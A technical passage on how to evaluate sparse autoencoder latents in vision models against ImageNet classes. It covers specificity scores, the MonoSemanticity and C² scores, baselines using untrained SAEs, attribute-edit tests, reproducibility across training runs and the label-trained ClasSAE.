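Merging also lowers the unit's effective number of classes from 3.3 to 1.7. The effect on coverage depends on the F1 threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the unit covers two of 1,000 classes before merging and one of 999 after. At 0.7, it covers none before merging and one after.

Merging suits only near-synonyms, and as with any grouping, one should choose which classes to merge before looking at the units. A space bar is part of a keyboard, so images of these two classes need several labels instead. The "tiger cat" class is harder still, because merging it with "tabby" would leave images of tigers in the merged class. OpenCLIP labelled 57% of the "tiger cat" training images as tabbies and 24% as tigers, and Kisel and colleagues take the second figure as an estimate of how many really are tigers.

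### Dog breeds and uneven detail

A perfect dog unit that fires equally on all 120 breeds has a label entropy of ln 120, or 4.79, while a perfect whale unit, with only two classes, has ln 2, or 0.69. The scores differ only because ImageNet divides dogs into more classes than whales.

Real latents show the same pattern. In an SAE trained on CLIP's class token with ImageNet photographs, latents for dogs had much higher label entropy than latents for other things, because the images that activated them most strongly showed many breeds. The units may be poor because the SAE failed to separate the breeds, or the classes may be too fine. About one in eight ImageNet photographs shows a dog, so a general dog latent efficiently reconstructs many activations, and it would look specific if ImageNet had a single "dog" class.

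The same SAE had a latent for Border terriers, so it hadn't missed every breed. A better test is to train a linear classifier on the layer's original activations to tell breeds apart. If that fails, the layer probably doesn't make the breeds easy to separate, so the problem probably isn't the SAE. If it succeeds but no latent or small set of latents can do the same, the SAE has lost or scattered the detail. Both interpretations can be partly right, since a dictionary can have an excellent dog latent and still be no use to someone who needs to identify beagles.

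Dog classes also strongly affect any average over classes. A set of units that covers 600 classes, none of them dogs, has a class coverage of 60%, but it covers 68% of the 880 non-dog classes. Both numbers are worth reporting.

### Backgrounds

A unit may detect what usually surrounds an object instead of the object itself. Kisel and colleagues list microphones and stages, and sea anemones and anemone fish, among the classes that mostly occur together. A stage detector could easily be mistaken for a microphone detector, which would inflate coverage. This distortion is hard to estimate because ImageNet labels only backgrounds that are also classes, which excludes grass and sky.

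Where both things have labels, one can compare the unit's firing rate on photographs with a microphone and no stage, and with a stage and no microphone. If it fires on 5% of the former and 85% of the latter, it is a stage detector. The newest re-annotation, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), adds boxes around objects as well as multiple labels. With those, one can cover the microphone, or crop the photograph to it, and see whether the unit still fires. (A cropped or covered image is also an unusual input, so small changes in response don't prove much.)

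### Should units belong to classes at all?

Even with perfect labels, class specificity would be a questionable goal, because a good detector may need to respond to several classes. A wheel detector, for example, should respond to cars, buses and bicycles. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) criticise explanation methods that assume concepts are class-specific. They built ImageNet classifiers with an SAE inside the network, where every class score is an exact sum of contributions from the SAE's latents. One latent for the colour yellow supplied 4.3% of a "school bus" score, and others responded to wheels, muzzles and helmets across many classes.

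Shared latents also helped explain errors. When the network mistook a basketball picture for volleyball, latents for balls, jerseys and limbs contributed to the scores for both classes. A method that extracted separate concepts for each class would not have shown that overlap.

One reply is that specificity describes a unit rather than grading it, and a low score for a wheel unit is correct because wheels aren't exclusive to one class. This seems right for individual units, but researchers often average specificity over a dictionary and treat a higher average as better. If an SAE replaced its wheel latent with separate latents for bus wheels, car wheels and bicycle wheels, its average specificity would rise, although the change isn't clearly an improvement. The objection therefore counts against using average specificity to measure quality, but not against using the specificity of individual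 units to find class detectors.

### The MonoSemanticity score

Some scores avoid class labels by asking whether the images that activate a unit resemble each other. The MonoSemanticity score, from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, uses a separate image encoder to judge the resemblance:

$$\mathrm{MS}_u = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n\, \tilde a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n\, \tilde a_m} .$$

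Here $\tilde a_n$ is the unit's response to image $n$, rescaled so that its lowest response is 0 and its highest is 1, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity between the encoder's vectors for images $n$ and $m$. The score is the average similarity over all pairs of images, with more weight on pairs in which both images activate the unit strongly.

Suppose a unit responds equally to two images of grey whales and two of quilts. If images of the same class have a similarity of 0.8, and a whale and a quilt have a similarity of 0.1, then two of the six pairs score 0.8 and four score 0.1, so the unit's score, which is their average, is 0.33. If we replace the quilts with killer whales, and the two kinds of whale have a similarity of 0.6, the score is 0.67. The score separates the whale unit from the polysemantic one without using WordNet.

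(The preprint of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* divides by the number of image pairs instead of the total weight. With that formula, a latent that fires on 50 of 50,000 images could score at most about one in a million, so the published scores near 1 must come from the version above.)

The researchers used DINOv2 as the encoder and asked people which of two units had top images that were more focused and more similar to each other. Over 1,000 questions, people agreed with the score 82.8% of the time. Agreement was 56.6% when two units' scores differed by less than 0.1, and 100% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9.

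In the CLIP layers studied, the highest score of any original neuron was 0.01. The best latents scored between 0.57 and 0.86 in SAEs as wide as the layer, and 1.00 in SAEs 64 times as wide. At equal width, about 90% of latents scored higher than the original neurons. Allowing fewer active latents also raised scores but made reconstruction worse.

The contrast with neurons is probably exaggerated, because the score depends on how weakly a unit responds to other images as well as on how similar its strongest images are. Suppose a neuron has a rescaled response of 1 to 50 koala images, 0 to one other image and 0.5 to the remaining 49,949. A threshold of 0.9 would make it a perfect koala detector, but pairs of koala images carry almost none of the total weight, so its score is about the average similarity of two random images. A latent that responds equally to the same koala images and is zero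 elsewhere would score the average similarity between koala images.

It can also inflate the scores of rare latents. A latent that fires on only two near-identical photographs scores almost 1, which might explain some of the perfect scores in the widest SAEs.

### FaCT's C²-score

The MonoSemanticity score compares whole images, so it may still give a wheel unit a low score. A school bus and a bicycle look different overall even if the unit responds only to their wheels. The C²-score in *FaCT* compares just the parts of the image that activate the unit. If $H_{ij}(I)$ is DINOv2's feature vector at position $(i,j)$ of image $I$, and $A^u_{ij}(I)$ is the share of the unit's response that comes from that position, then

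$$e_u(I) = \sum_{i,j} A^u_{ij}(I)\, H_{ij}(I), \qquad \text{consistency}_u = \sum_{I \ne J} S_u(I)\, S_u(J) \cos\big(e_u(I), e_u(J)\big) ,$$

where $S_u(I)$ is image $I$'s share of the unit's total response. The C²-score is the average consistency over units minus the consistency of a made-up unit with random positions. Subtracting this baseline matters when comparing methods, because concepts extracted from a single class would otherwise score well just because all the images show similar things.

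SAE latents scored 0.37 on average, compared with 0.09 for the original channels. In one layer of a DenseNet (a convolutional network), the scores were 0.39 and 0.11. Inserting the SAEs lowered accuracy by less than three percentage points. In a study, 38 volunteers also rated the latents as far more interpretable than the channels.

The formula has a small bias against units that respond to few images. The weights $S_u(I)S_u(J)$ don't sum to 1 once we exclude pairs of an image with itself, so a unit that responds equally to $n$ images can score at most $1 - 1/n$. This limit is 0.5 for two images and 0.98 for 50. A bigger practical obstacle is that computing the score requires knowing which pixels caused a response. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues can calculate this exactly because of how they designed their networks, but an ordinary classifier requires an approximation.

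### How much the encoder matters

Replacing labels with an encoder creates a new dependence. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* calculated MonoSemanticity scores for the same SAEs with three encoders. CLIP consistently gave the highest scores and DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, the lowest. The order matches how similar each encoder makes any two images look:

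| Encoder | Average similarity of two images | MonoSemanticity scores |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.52 | Highest |
| BLIP2 | 0.33 | Intermediate |
| DINOv3 | 0.07 | Lowest |

A unit that fires at random would therefore score about 0.52 with CLIP and 0.07 with DINOv3, so a score of 0.60 is slightly above chance with CLIP but far above it with DINOv3. A simple correction is to subtract the average similarity and divide by the largest possible improvement over that average. The score of 0.60 then becomes 0.17 with CLIP and 0.57 with DINOv3. This sets chance to zero for both encoders, although they may still differ in which images they place close together. Scores that all use the same encoder, such as the DINOv2 results above, don't have this problem.

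### Latent activation coherence

The same paper proposes a score that needs neither labels nor a separate encoder. It describes each image by the set of SAE latents that are active on it. If $B_n$ is that set for image $n$, the score for a latent is the average of

$$\frac{|B_n \cap B_m|}{|B_n \cup B_m|}$$

over pairs of images that activate the latent (at most 1,000 random pairs). The idea is that images with bird wings should also activate latents for beaks and feathers. If two images each activate four latents and share three of them, the pair scores 3/5, or 0.6. The images that activate a polysemantic latent should share few others.

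For SAEs trained on DINOv3, this score agreed well with the MonoSemanticity score, with rank correlations above 0.75 in 16 of 18 SAEs. For CLIP, the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.90.

In the paper's deletion tests on 100 classes, described earlier, deleting latents tended to reduce accuracy on the targeted class more for SAEs with higher average coherence. With CLIP and four deleted latents, the accuracy loss had a correlation of 0.86 with coherence and 0.65 with the MonoSemanticity score, but for DINOv3 the MonoSemanticity score had the higher correlation.

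The SAEs differed in how many latents they allowed to be active, which directly affects coherence. The latent under study is always active for both images, so two images that share no other active latents still score 1/19 (0.053) with 10 active latents per image, and 1/127 (0.008) with 64. SAEs with fewer active latents also tended to lose more accuracy when the researchers deleted one or a few latents, so some of the correlation may come from the number of active latents rather than from coherence.

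Like the MonoSemanticity score, coherence can be low for a latent that always detects the same thing. A wheel latent, for example, fires in varied surroundings, so its images may share few other latents. Feature splitting can also lower coherence, because two similar images may activate different latents for the same concept.

None of these three scores identifies the class a unit detects, so they can't measure class coverage. They are most useful alongside class scores, because disagreements between the two show which units to inspect. The sunglasses unit would have a precision of only 0.46 but probably a high MonoSemanticity score, which suggests looking for a duplicate class or a family. A unit with high precision for "planetarium" and an unusually high MonoSemanticity score may have learned to recognize a single building.

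## Baselines and fair comparison between sets of units

One sparse autoencoder may cover more of ImageNet's classes than another, say 600 rather than 500, just because it has more latents or more latents active on each image, not because it has learned more about the classes. A fair comparison must include baselines that have learned less, or nothing, and score them by the same rules.

### Lucky matches in large dictionaries

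Class coverage uses the best unit for each class, so every extra unit is another chance of a lucky match. Suppose a latent with random weights has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching an F1 of 0.3 for a given class. If the latents are independent, the expected share of classes that $m$ of them cover at this threshold is

$$1 - (1-p)^m, \qquad p = 0.0001 .$$

This is about 10% for 1,000 latents and 80% for 16,000, although neither SAE has had any training.

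Random weights are a stricter baseline than random firing. If 8,192 latents each fired on 195 validation images at random, the best one for a class would usually fire on only three or four of that class's 50 images, for an F1 of about 0.03. A latent with random weights can do better because it computes a weighted sum of the model's activations, which are already similar for photographs of the same class. If its direction happens to point towards the activations for beagles, it will fire on many beagle photographs.

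Klotz and colleagues correct for this by scoring an untrained SAE of the same size with the same matching rule:

$$\text{adjusted matching score} = \text{matching score} - F_{1,\text{untrained}} .$$

The matching score is the mean F1 over all concepts, using each concept's best latent or small set of latents. An untrained TopK SAE's score rose steadily as its dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 latents, in all four combinations of two datasets and two vision models.

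The correction can reverse a ranking, as these made-up scores show:

| | 1,000 latents | 16,000 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Trained SAE | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Untrained SAE | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Difference | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Difference as a share of the largest possible difference | 0.42 | 0.41 |

The larger dictionary has the higher raw score but the lower adjusted one. Subtraction puts it at a slight disadvantage, because even a perfect SAE with 16,000 latents could score only 0.85 after the adjustment, compared with 0.95 for the smaller one. Dividing by these limits makes the two almost equal. Neither score alone is therefore a good basis for a conclusion. Plotting the untrained SAE's coverage curve beside the trained one's shows the comparison at every threshold.

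An untrained SAE is still a fairly weak baseline. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a stronger one that keeps either the encoder or the decoder at its random starting values and trains the rest. On a sparse probing test with five latents, these half-random SAEs came within 3–8% of fully trained ones. That test used language models, so the gap may be different for ImageNet classes. If it were equally small, most of a trained SAE's score would be weak evidence about the particular directions it had learned.

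### Shuffled labels, neurons and equal sparsity

Shuffling the labels across images tests whether the selection procedure alone can produce a high score. It keeps every class's size and every unit's firing rate but breaks the link between a unit's firing and an image's class. Shuffling only the class names leaves coverage unchanged, because it just reorders the table's columns. On ImageNet, single units should score close to zero after the labels are shuffled across images. A higher score would point to a fault such as choosing and scoring large sets of units on the same images.

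Scoring the model's own neurons shows whether the dictionary adds anything to them. A layer may have 768 neurons and an SAE 12,288 latents, so a fair comparison also needs scores for random subsets of 768 latents. Neurons often respond to every image, so a fair threshold would let each one fire about as often as a typical latent. Comparing the latents with an equal number of random directions tests whether training mattered or any large set of directions would do. Olson and colleagues used both baselines for their ontological coverage counts.

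A linear classifier trained on the original activations provides an upper reference. Klotz and colleagues trained one for each concept, and every type of SAE scored well below these classifiers. When a class has no good latent but the linear classifier recognises it easily, the layer contains the information but the SAE hasn't isolated it.

The sets also need to be equally sparse. Jacquier and colleagues kept the dictionary at 8,192 latents and varied only $k$, the number of latents active on each image. The table gives the average share of a latent's firings that come from its most common class, with and without their penalty on unselected latents.

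| SAE | $k = 32$ | $k = 64$ | $k = 128$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no penalty | 0.220 | 0.150 | 0.103 |
| CLIP, with penalty | 0.278 | 0.207 | 0.124 |
| Supervised vision transformer, no penalty | 0.244 | 0.127 | 0.065 |
| Supervised vision transformer, with penalty | 0.384 | 0.174 | 0.079 |

The penalty raises the specificity score at every $k$, but changing $k$ matters just as much. An SAE with the penalty at $k = 64$ scores lower than one without it at $k = 32$, so comparing only those two would make the penalty look harmful. A smaller $k$ also makes reconstruction worse, so reports of the specificity score should include the share of variance that the SAE reconstructs. For CLIP without the penalty, that share falls from 0.873 at $k = 128$ to 0.775 at $k = 32$.

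Dictionaries of different sizes can't have both the same number of active latents per image ($k$) and the same average firing rate per latent, so a comparison can equalize only one of these measures of sparsity. With $k = 32$, the average latent fires on 25% of images in a dictionary of 128 latents and on 0.8% in a dictionary of 4,096. Comparisons usually use equal $k$, but the difference in firing rates can then account for part of any difference in specificity.

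### Changing one attribute of an image

None of these controls can distinguish a latent that responds to a concept from one that responds to something that accompanies it. Klotz and colleagues describe a latent that best matched "sports ball" in COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. The four images that activated it most strongly all involved tennis, but one had no visible ball.

The synCUB and synCOCO datasets contain pairs of images that differ in one respect. For synCUB, an image generator edited photographs of birds, for example by changing a solid breast to a spotted one, while keeping the bird, its pose and the background the same. The final set has 2,933 pairs covering 43 attributes. For synCOCO, the generator removed one kind of object from a scene, such as an umbrella or a car, which produced 2,534 usable pairs covering 79 categories.

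People checked every synCOCO pair that was kept, but only the synCUB pairs that a classifier had flagged as suspicious. In a blind recheck, they rejected 10.7% of a sample of unflagged synCUB pairs, so about one in ten of the unchecked pairs may be faulty.

The targeted attribute perturbation alignment score (TAPAScore) measures whether a concept's latents react correctly to the edit. Let $a_{\text{add}}(x)$ be 1 if at least one latent matched to the added attribute fires on image $x$, and 0 otherwise, and define $a_{\text{rem}}(x)$ in the same way for the removed attribute. If $\hat x$ is the edited image, then

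$$\delta_{\text{add}} = a_{\text{add}}(\hat x) - a_{\text{add}}(x), \qquad \delta_{\text{rem}} = a_{\text{rem}}(\hat x) - a_{\text{rem}}(x),$$

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \operatorname{mean}(\delta_{\text{add}}) - \operatorname{mean}(\delta_{\text{rem}}),$$

with both means taken over all pairs.

Suppose 100 pairs change a solid breast to a spotted one. The "spotted" latents switch on in 60 pairs and off in 5, so the first mean is 0.55. The "solid" latents switch off in 50 and on in 10, so the second is −0.40. The TAPAScore is the first mean minus the second, or 0.95 out of a possible 2. synCOCO only removes objects, so the first term is always zero there and the maximum score is 1. Scores on the two datasets therefore aren't directly comparable.

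An SAE's latents could also change no matter which attribute is edited. To check for this, the researchers measured how often the latents matched to unedited attributes changed state. The average was 0.12 on synCOCO and 0.21 on synCUB, which they consider low. Still, editing one attribute on synCUB switched the latents for about one in five others, so the response is far from perfectly selective. Some of those changes may come from flaws in the edited images.

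### Metrics that fail to notice training

Klotz and colleagues tested whether common metrics can distinguish trained SAEs from an untrained TopK SAE and from random activations. Their results are for CLIP.

| Metric | What it measures | Untrained SAE compared with trained ones |
|---|---|---|
| Matching score | F1 between latents and annotated concepts | Clearly lower |
| TAPAScore | Correct response to an edited attribute | Close to zero |
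| MonoSemanticity score | Similarity of the images that activate a latent | Little difference |
| Feature Monosemanticity Score | How well latents predict annotated concepts | Little difference for birds, lower for COCO |
| CKNNA | Whether images keep the same nearest neighbours | Higher |

CKNNA's failure is unsurprising, because random projections tend to keep similar images close together. That may also explain why the MonoSemanticity score barely changes, since an untrained latent can respond to a group of similar images without representing any nameable concept. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that this score was designed for individual latents, not whole SAEs, so the comparison isn't entirely fair to it.

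This result further weakens the contrast between SAE latents and CLIP's neurons on the MonoSemanticity score. That comparison didn't include an untrained SAE, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from training and how much from sparse firing.

### Better matches, worse responses

The same study trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents. It also included JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate firing threshold for each latent. For bird attributes on CLIP, the adjusted matching score of the TopK SAEs rose up to 2,048 latents, but their TAPAScore peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. BatchTopK SAEs did best at 512 latents and Matryoshka SAEs at 256, and for both types the two scores moved together.

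On COCO, matching improved with size for all four SAE types and levelled off at around 512 to 1,024 latents. Beyond that, the TAPAScore fell for TopK and BatchTopK, while for JumpReLU it fell at 4,096 latents. Matryoshka SAEs kept improving up to 2,048 latents but scored lower overall. The declines were milder on DINOv2, where the Matryoshka SAEs for birds gave their best responses at the largest sizes.

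Across all the configurations on CLIP, matching score and TAPAScore were positively correlated for birds. On COCO, the correlation was close to zero for sets of up to three latents and negative for single latents. A good statistical match is therefore weak evidence that a latent's activation will fall when the object is removed from the image.

Klotz and colleagues conclude that very large dictionaries can be less interpretable and recommend moderate ones. They also varied the number of active latents in a TopK SAE with 1,024 latents and found that 16 or 32 active latents gave the best compromise.

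A lower TAPAScore may come from silent latents rather than from latents that respond in the wrong direction. Latents in larger dictionaries fire less often, so more of them may stay silent both before and after an edit, which counts as zero. Reporting silent pairs separately from wrong responses would distinguish these explanations. Overfitting may also lower the score for birds, because the test reconstruction error of BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs increased with dictionary size.

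The recommended dictionary sizes shouldn't be applied to ImageNet. These experiments used 312 bird attributes and 80 object categories, and a dictionary of 512 latents couldn't have a separate latent for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Even the largest dictionary tested was half the size of those that Jacquier and colleagues trained on ImageNet. The test itself would carry over, because an image generator could remove a microphone from a stage and leave a more natural picture than covering it up does.

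### Does another training run find the same latents?

Two SAEs trained with the same settings and data can differ because their initial weights and the order of the training images are random. For each type of SAE, *Beyond SAEs* paired the latents from two runs one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity, and averaged the similarity over the pairs. The similarity of only 0.56 for TopK latents, mentioned earlier, comes from this comparison.

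The table gives results for CLIP, with 12,288 latents and about 128 active at a time. Its first column pairs latents by the directions of their decoder columns. Its second column pairs them by their mean activations on each of the 50,000 validation images. A value of 1 means the two are identical.

| Type of SAE | Similarity of directions | Similarity of responses |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.53 | 0.62 |
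| TopK | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| BatchTopK | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Matryoshka | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| MP-SAE | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| iSAE | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| ConSDL | 0.78 | 0.84 |

The second column matters more for class detection, because two latents can fire on the same photographs even if their directions differ somewhat. TopK latents are more repeatable by that measure than by direction, but many still have no close counterpart. ConSDL does best in both columns. About 9,000 of its latents had an average direction similarity above 0.7 across runs, compared with about 4,000 for the ReLU SAE. However, ConSDL takes about ten times as long to train per activation as a TopK SAE.

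Duplicate latents can inflate measures of repeatability. A version of ConSDL without its penalty on similar latents reached a direction similarity of 0.85, higher than the full method's, but on average 5,564 of its 12,288 latents were near-copies of others. Reports of repeatability should therefore include a count of duplicates.

Agreement between runs is useful evidence that the latents are correct, but not proof, because two runs can make the same mistake. On artificial data with known directions, SAEs whose directions agreed more between runs also recovered the true directions better, with a correlation of 0.90.

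More training data may help. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on different amounts of activation data from language models with a reference trained on 500 million activations. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both picked the same partner in the reference and both similarities exceeded 0.7. For BatchTopK SAEs on the language model Gemma-2-2B, the share of such latents was:

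| Training activations | Same partner | Same partner and similarity above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

Finding a partner for a latent is much easier than finding another latent that represents the same feature. In one moderately similar pair from a ReLU SAE, the latent from the smaller run responded to medical topics, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code.

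Several overall scores, including single-latent probing and Targeted Probe Perturbation, were already close to the reference at 5 million activations. This matches the earlier result for CLIP, where average scores barely changed between runs even though the latents did. Ghosh and colleagues recommend checking reproducibility explicitly whenever a claim concerns individual latents.

Their experiment varied the amount of data as well as the seed, and language models may behave differently from image models. The result is still a reason for caution about SAEs trained only on ImageNet's class tokens, because they have only about 1.28 million distinct activations to learn from, however many times training repeats them.

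Neither study measured whether latents for the same classes reappear across runs, which is what matters here. If three runs each cover 600 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they may all cover the same 600, or they may share only about 216 if the covered classes are independent between runs. It therefore makes sense to report the number of classes covered in all runs, as well as the average coverage and its spread.

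For each covered class, one can also take the best latent from one run, match it to a latent in another run by comparing their responses to held-out images, and check whether the matched latent is the other run's best for that class. If it usually isn't, a claim such as "this SAE has a limousine latent" may not hold for another training run.

### ClasSAE, an autoencoder trained with class labels

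Another way to get repeatable class units is to use the labels during training. Stępień and colleagues do this in ClasSAE, whose learned table of latents against classes came up earlier. Each of its 16,384 latents has a row of 1,000 trainable numbers, $\Lambda_i$, that express how strongly the latent should belong to each class. These numbers would mean little if every latent could belong to every class, so the method limits the total:

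$$k_i = \rho d \cdot \operatorname{softmax}(\kappa)_i, \qquad M_i = \operatorname{SoftTopK}(\Lambda_i, k_i) .$$

Here $d$ is the number of latents and $\rho$ is the average number of classes per latent, which the researchers set to 40. The trainable vector $\kappa$ divides the total among the latents, which gives latent $i$ a budget of $k_i$ classes. SoftTopK, a smooth version of top-k selection, gives each class a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights in row $i$ add up to $k_i$.

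The agreement loss connects this table with the latents that each image activates:

$$s_c(x) = \sum_i \pi_i(x)\, M_{ic}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{agr}} = -\operatorname{mean}_x\, s_{y(x)}(x),$$

where $\pi_i(x)$ is latent $i$'s share of the image's active latents and $y(x)$ is the image's label. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus 0.2 times this loss and a term that revives inactive latents. The loss changes the table to fit the latents that fire, and it also changes the encoder so that images activate latents belonging to their class.

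The chosen loss rewards precision, the fraction of an image's active latents that belong to its class. If a quilt image activates eight latents and six of them are quilt latents, the score is 6/8, or 0.75, whether the class has six latents in total or 40. With 40, recall would be 6/40, and training for recall would push every quilt image to activate every quilt latent, including those for other styles of quilt. This loss lets a class have many latents with only a few active on each image, and it does not push any single latent to detect the whole class.

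The basic loss doesn't penalise agreement with wrong classes. The default is a contrastive version that raises the true class's score relative to the others, which makes the table work much like a classifier.

### What ClasSAE achieves on ImageNet

Stępień and colleagues trained each method with five seeds on CLIP activations for ImageNet's training images, and tested on the validation set. They aimed for about 380 active latents per image. The agreement column compares each latent's list of classes from training with a list calculated afterwards from validation images. The second list is based on how much more often the latent fires on a class than it does overall. An F1 of 1 means the two lists are identical. For the ordinary SAEs, the training list comes from the same kind of calculation.

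Each image's predicted class is the one with the highest $s_c(x)$. The last three columns give Targeted Probe Perturbation scores after ablating 20, 200 or 600 latents per class, for 50 randomly chosen classes.

| SAE | Agreement (F1) | Accuracy | 20 latents | 200 latents | 600 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.35 | 0.2% | 0.450 | 0.266 | 0.051 |
| TopK | 0.18 | 61.1% | 0.423 | 0.304 | 0.067 |
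| JumpReLU | 0.46 | 67.8% | 0.102 | 0.463 | 0.281 |
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 0.68 | 76.0% | 0.428 | 0.465 | 0.432 |
| ClasSAE, shuffled labels | 0.01 | 0.1% | 0.453 | 0.272 | 0.052 |
| ClasSAE Hard | 0.85 | 78.9% | 0.064 | 0.479 | 0.517 |

ClasSAE Hard, the version the researchers recommend, uses the ordinary BatchTopK rule. It leads clearly on agreement, but its accuracy is only three percentage points higher than that of the ReLU SAE, which was trained without labels. The BatchTopK SAE scores 0.2%, but its latents must carry class information, because ablating 20 of them harms the targeted class about as selectively as it does with the best method. The prediction rule doesn't suit that SAE. Training a linear classifier on each SAE's latents would give a fairer comparison.

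The perturbation results depend heavily on the number of latents ablated. ClasSAE Hard is among the worst with 20 and the best with 600, which suggests that it spreads a class over hundreds of latents. The researchers also tried weakening each latent according to its association with the class, which avoids choosing how many to ablate. The gap was then much smaller, with ClasSAE Hard scoring 0.469 and JumpReLU 0.453.

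High alignment with classes also does not mean high specificity. With about 380 active latents per image, at most about 4% of an average latent's firings can come from one class. The learned table assigns each latent 40 classes on average and each class about 655 latents. Some latents are far more specific. In a separate demonstration on image patches, a latent with a budget of 1 responded mainly to the Siamese cat in a photograph of a cat and a dog.

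The alignment has a price in reconstruction. ClasSAE Hard leaves 9.0% of the variance unexplained, compared with 2.7% for BatchTopK.

### How much of the alignment is built in

ClasSAE is trained to make its latents agree with the labels, and the evaluation measures that same agreement. Some of its success therefore follows directly from its training, and finding class detectors among its latents is expected, as it is in a classifier's output layer.

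Agreement on held-out images shows that the table didn't merely memorise the training set. The shuffled-label version had the same architecture and loss but almost no agreement, so the result depends on real class information. Targeted Probe Perturbation is somewhat more independent because it uses separately trained probes, although these recognise the same ImageNet classes.

Held-out images can't correct mistakes that the training and validation labels share, such as the domestic ferrets labelled "black-footed ferret".

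They also can't show whether CLIP's activations would separate into these units without the labels. A more informative test would train ClasSAE on images from all 1,000 classes but label only 500 of the classes, then compare its latents for the unlabelled classes with those of an ordinary SAE of the same size and sparsity. If ClasSAE did better on the unlabelled classes, the labels would have improved how the dictionary separates objects in general. If it did better only on the labelled classes, its advantage would come from being trained to separate those particular classes.
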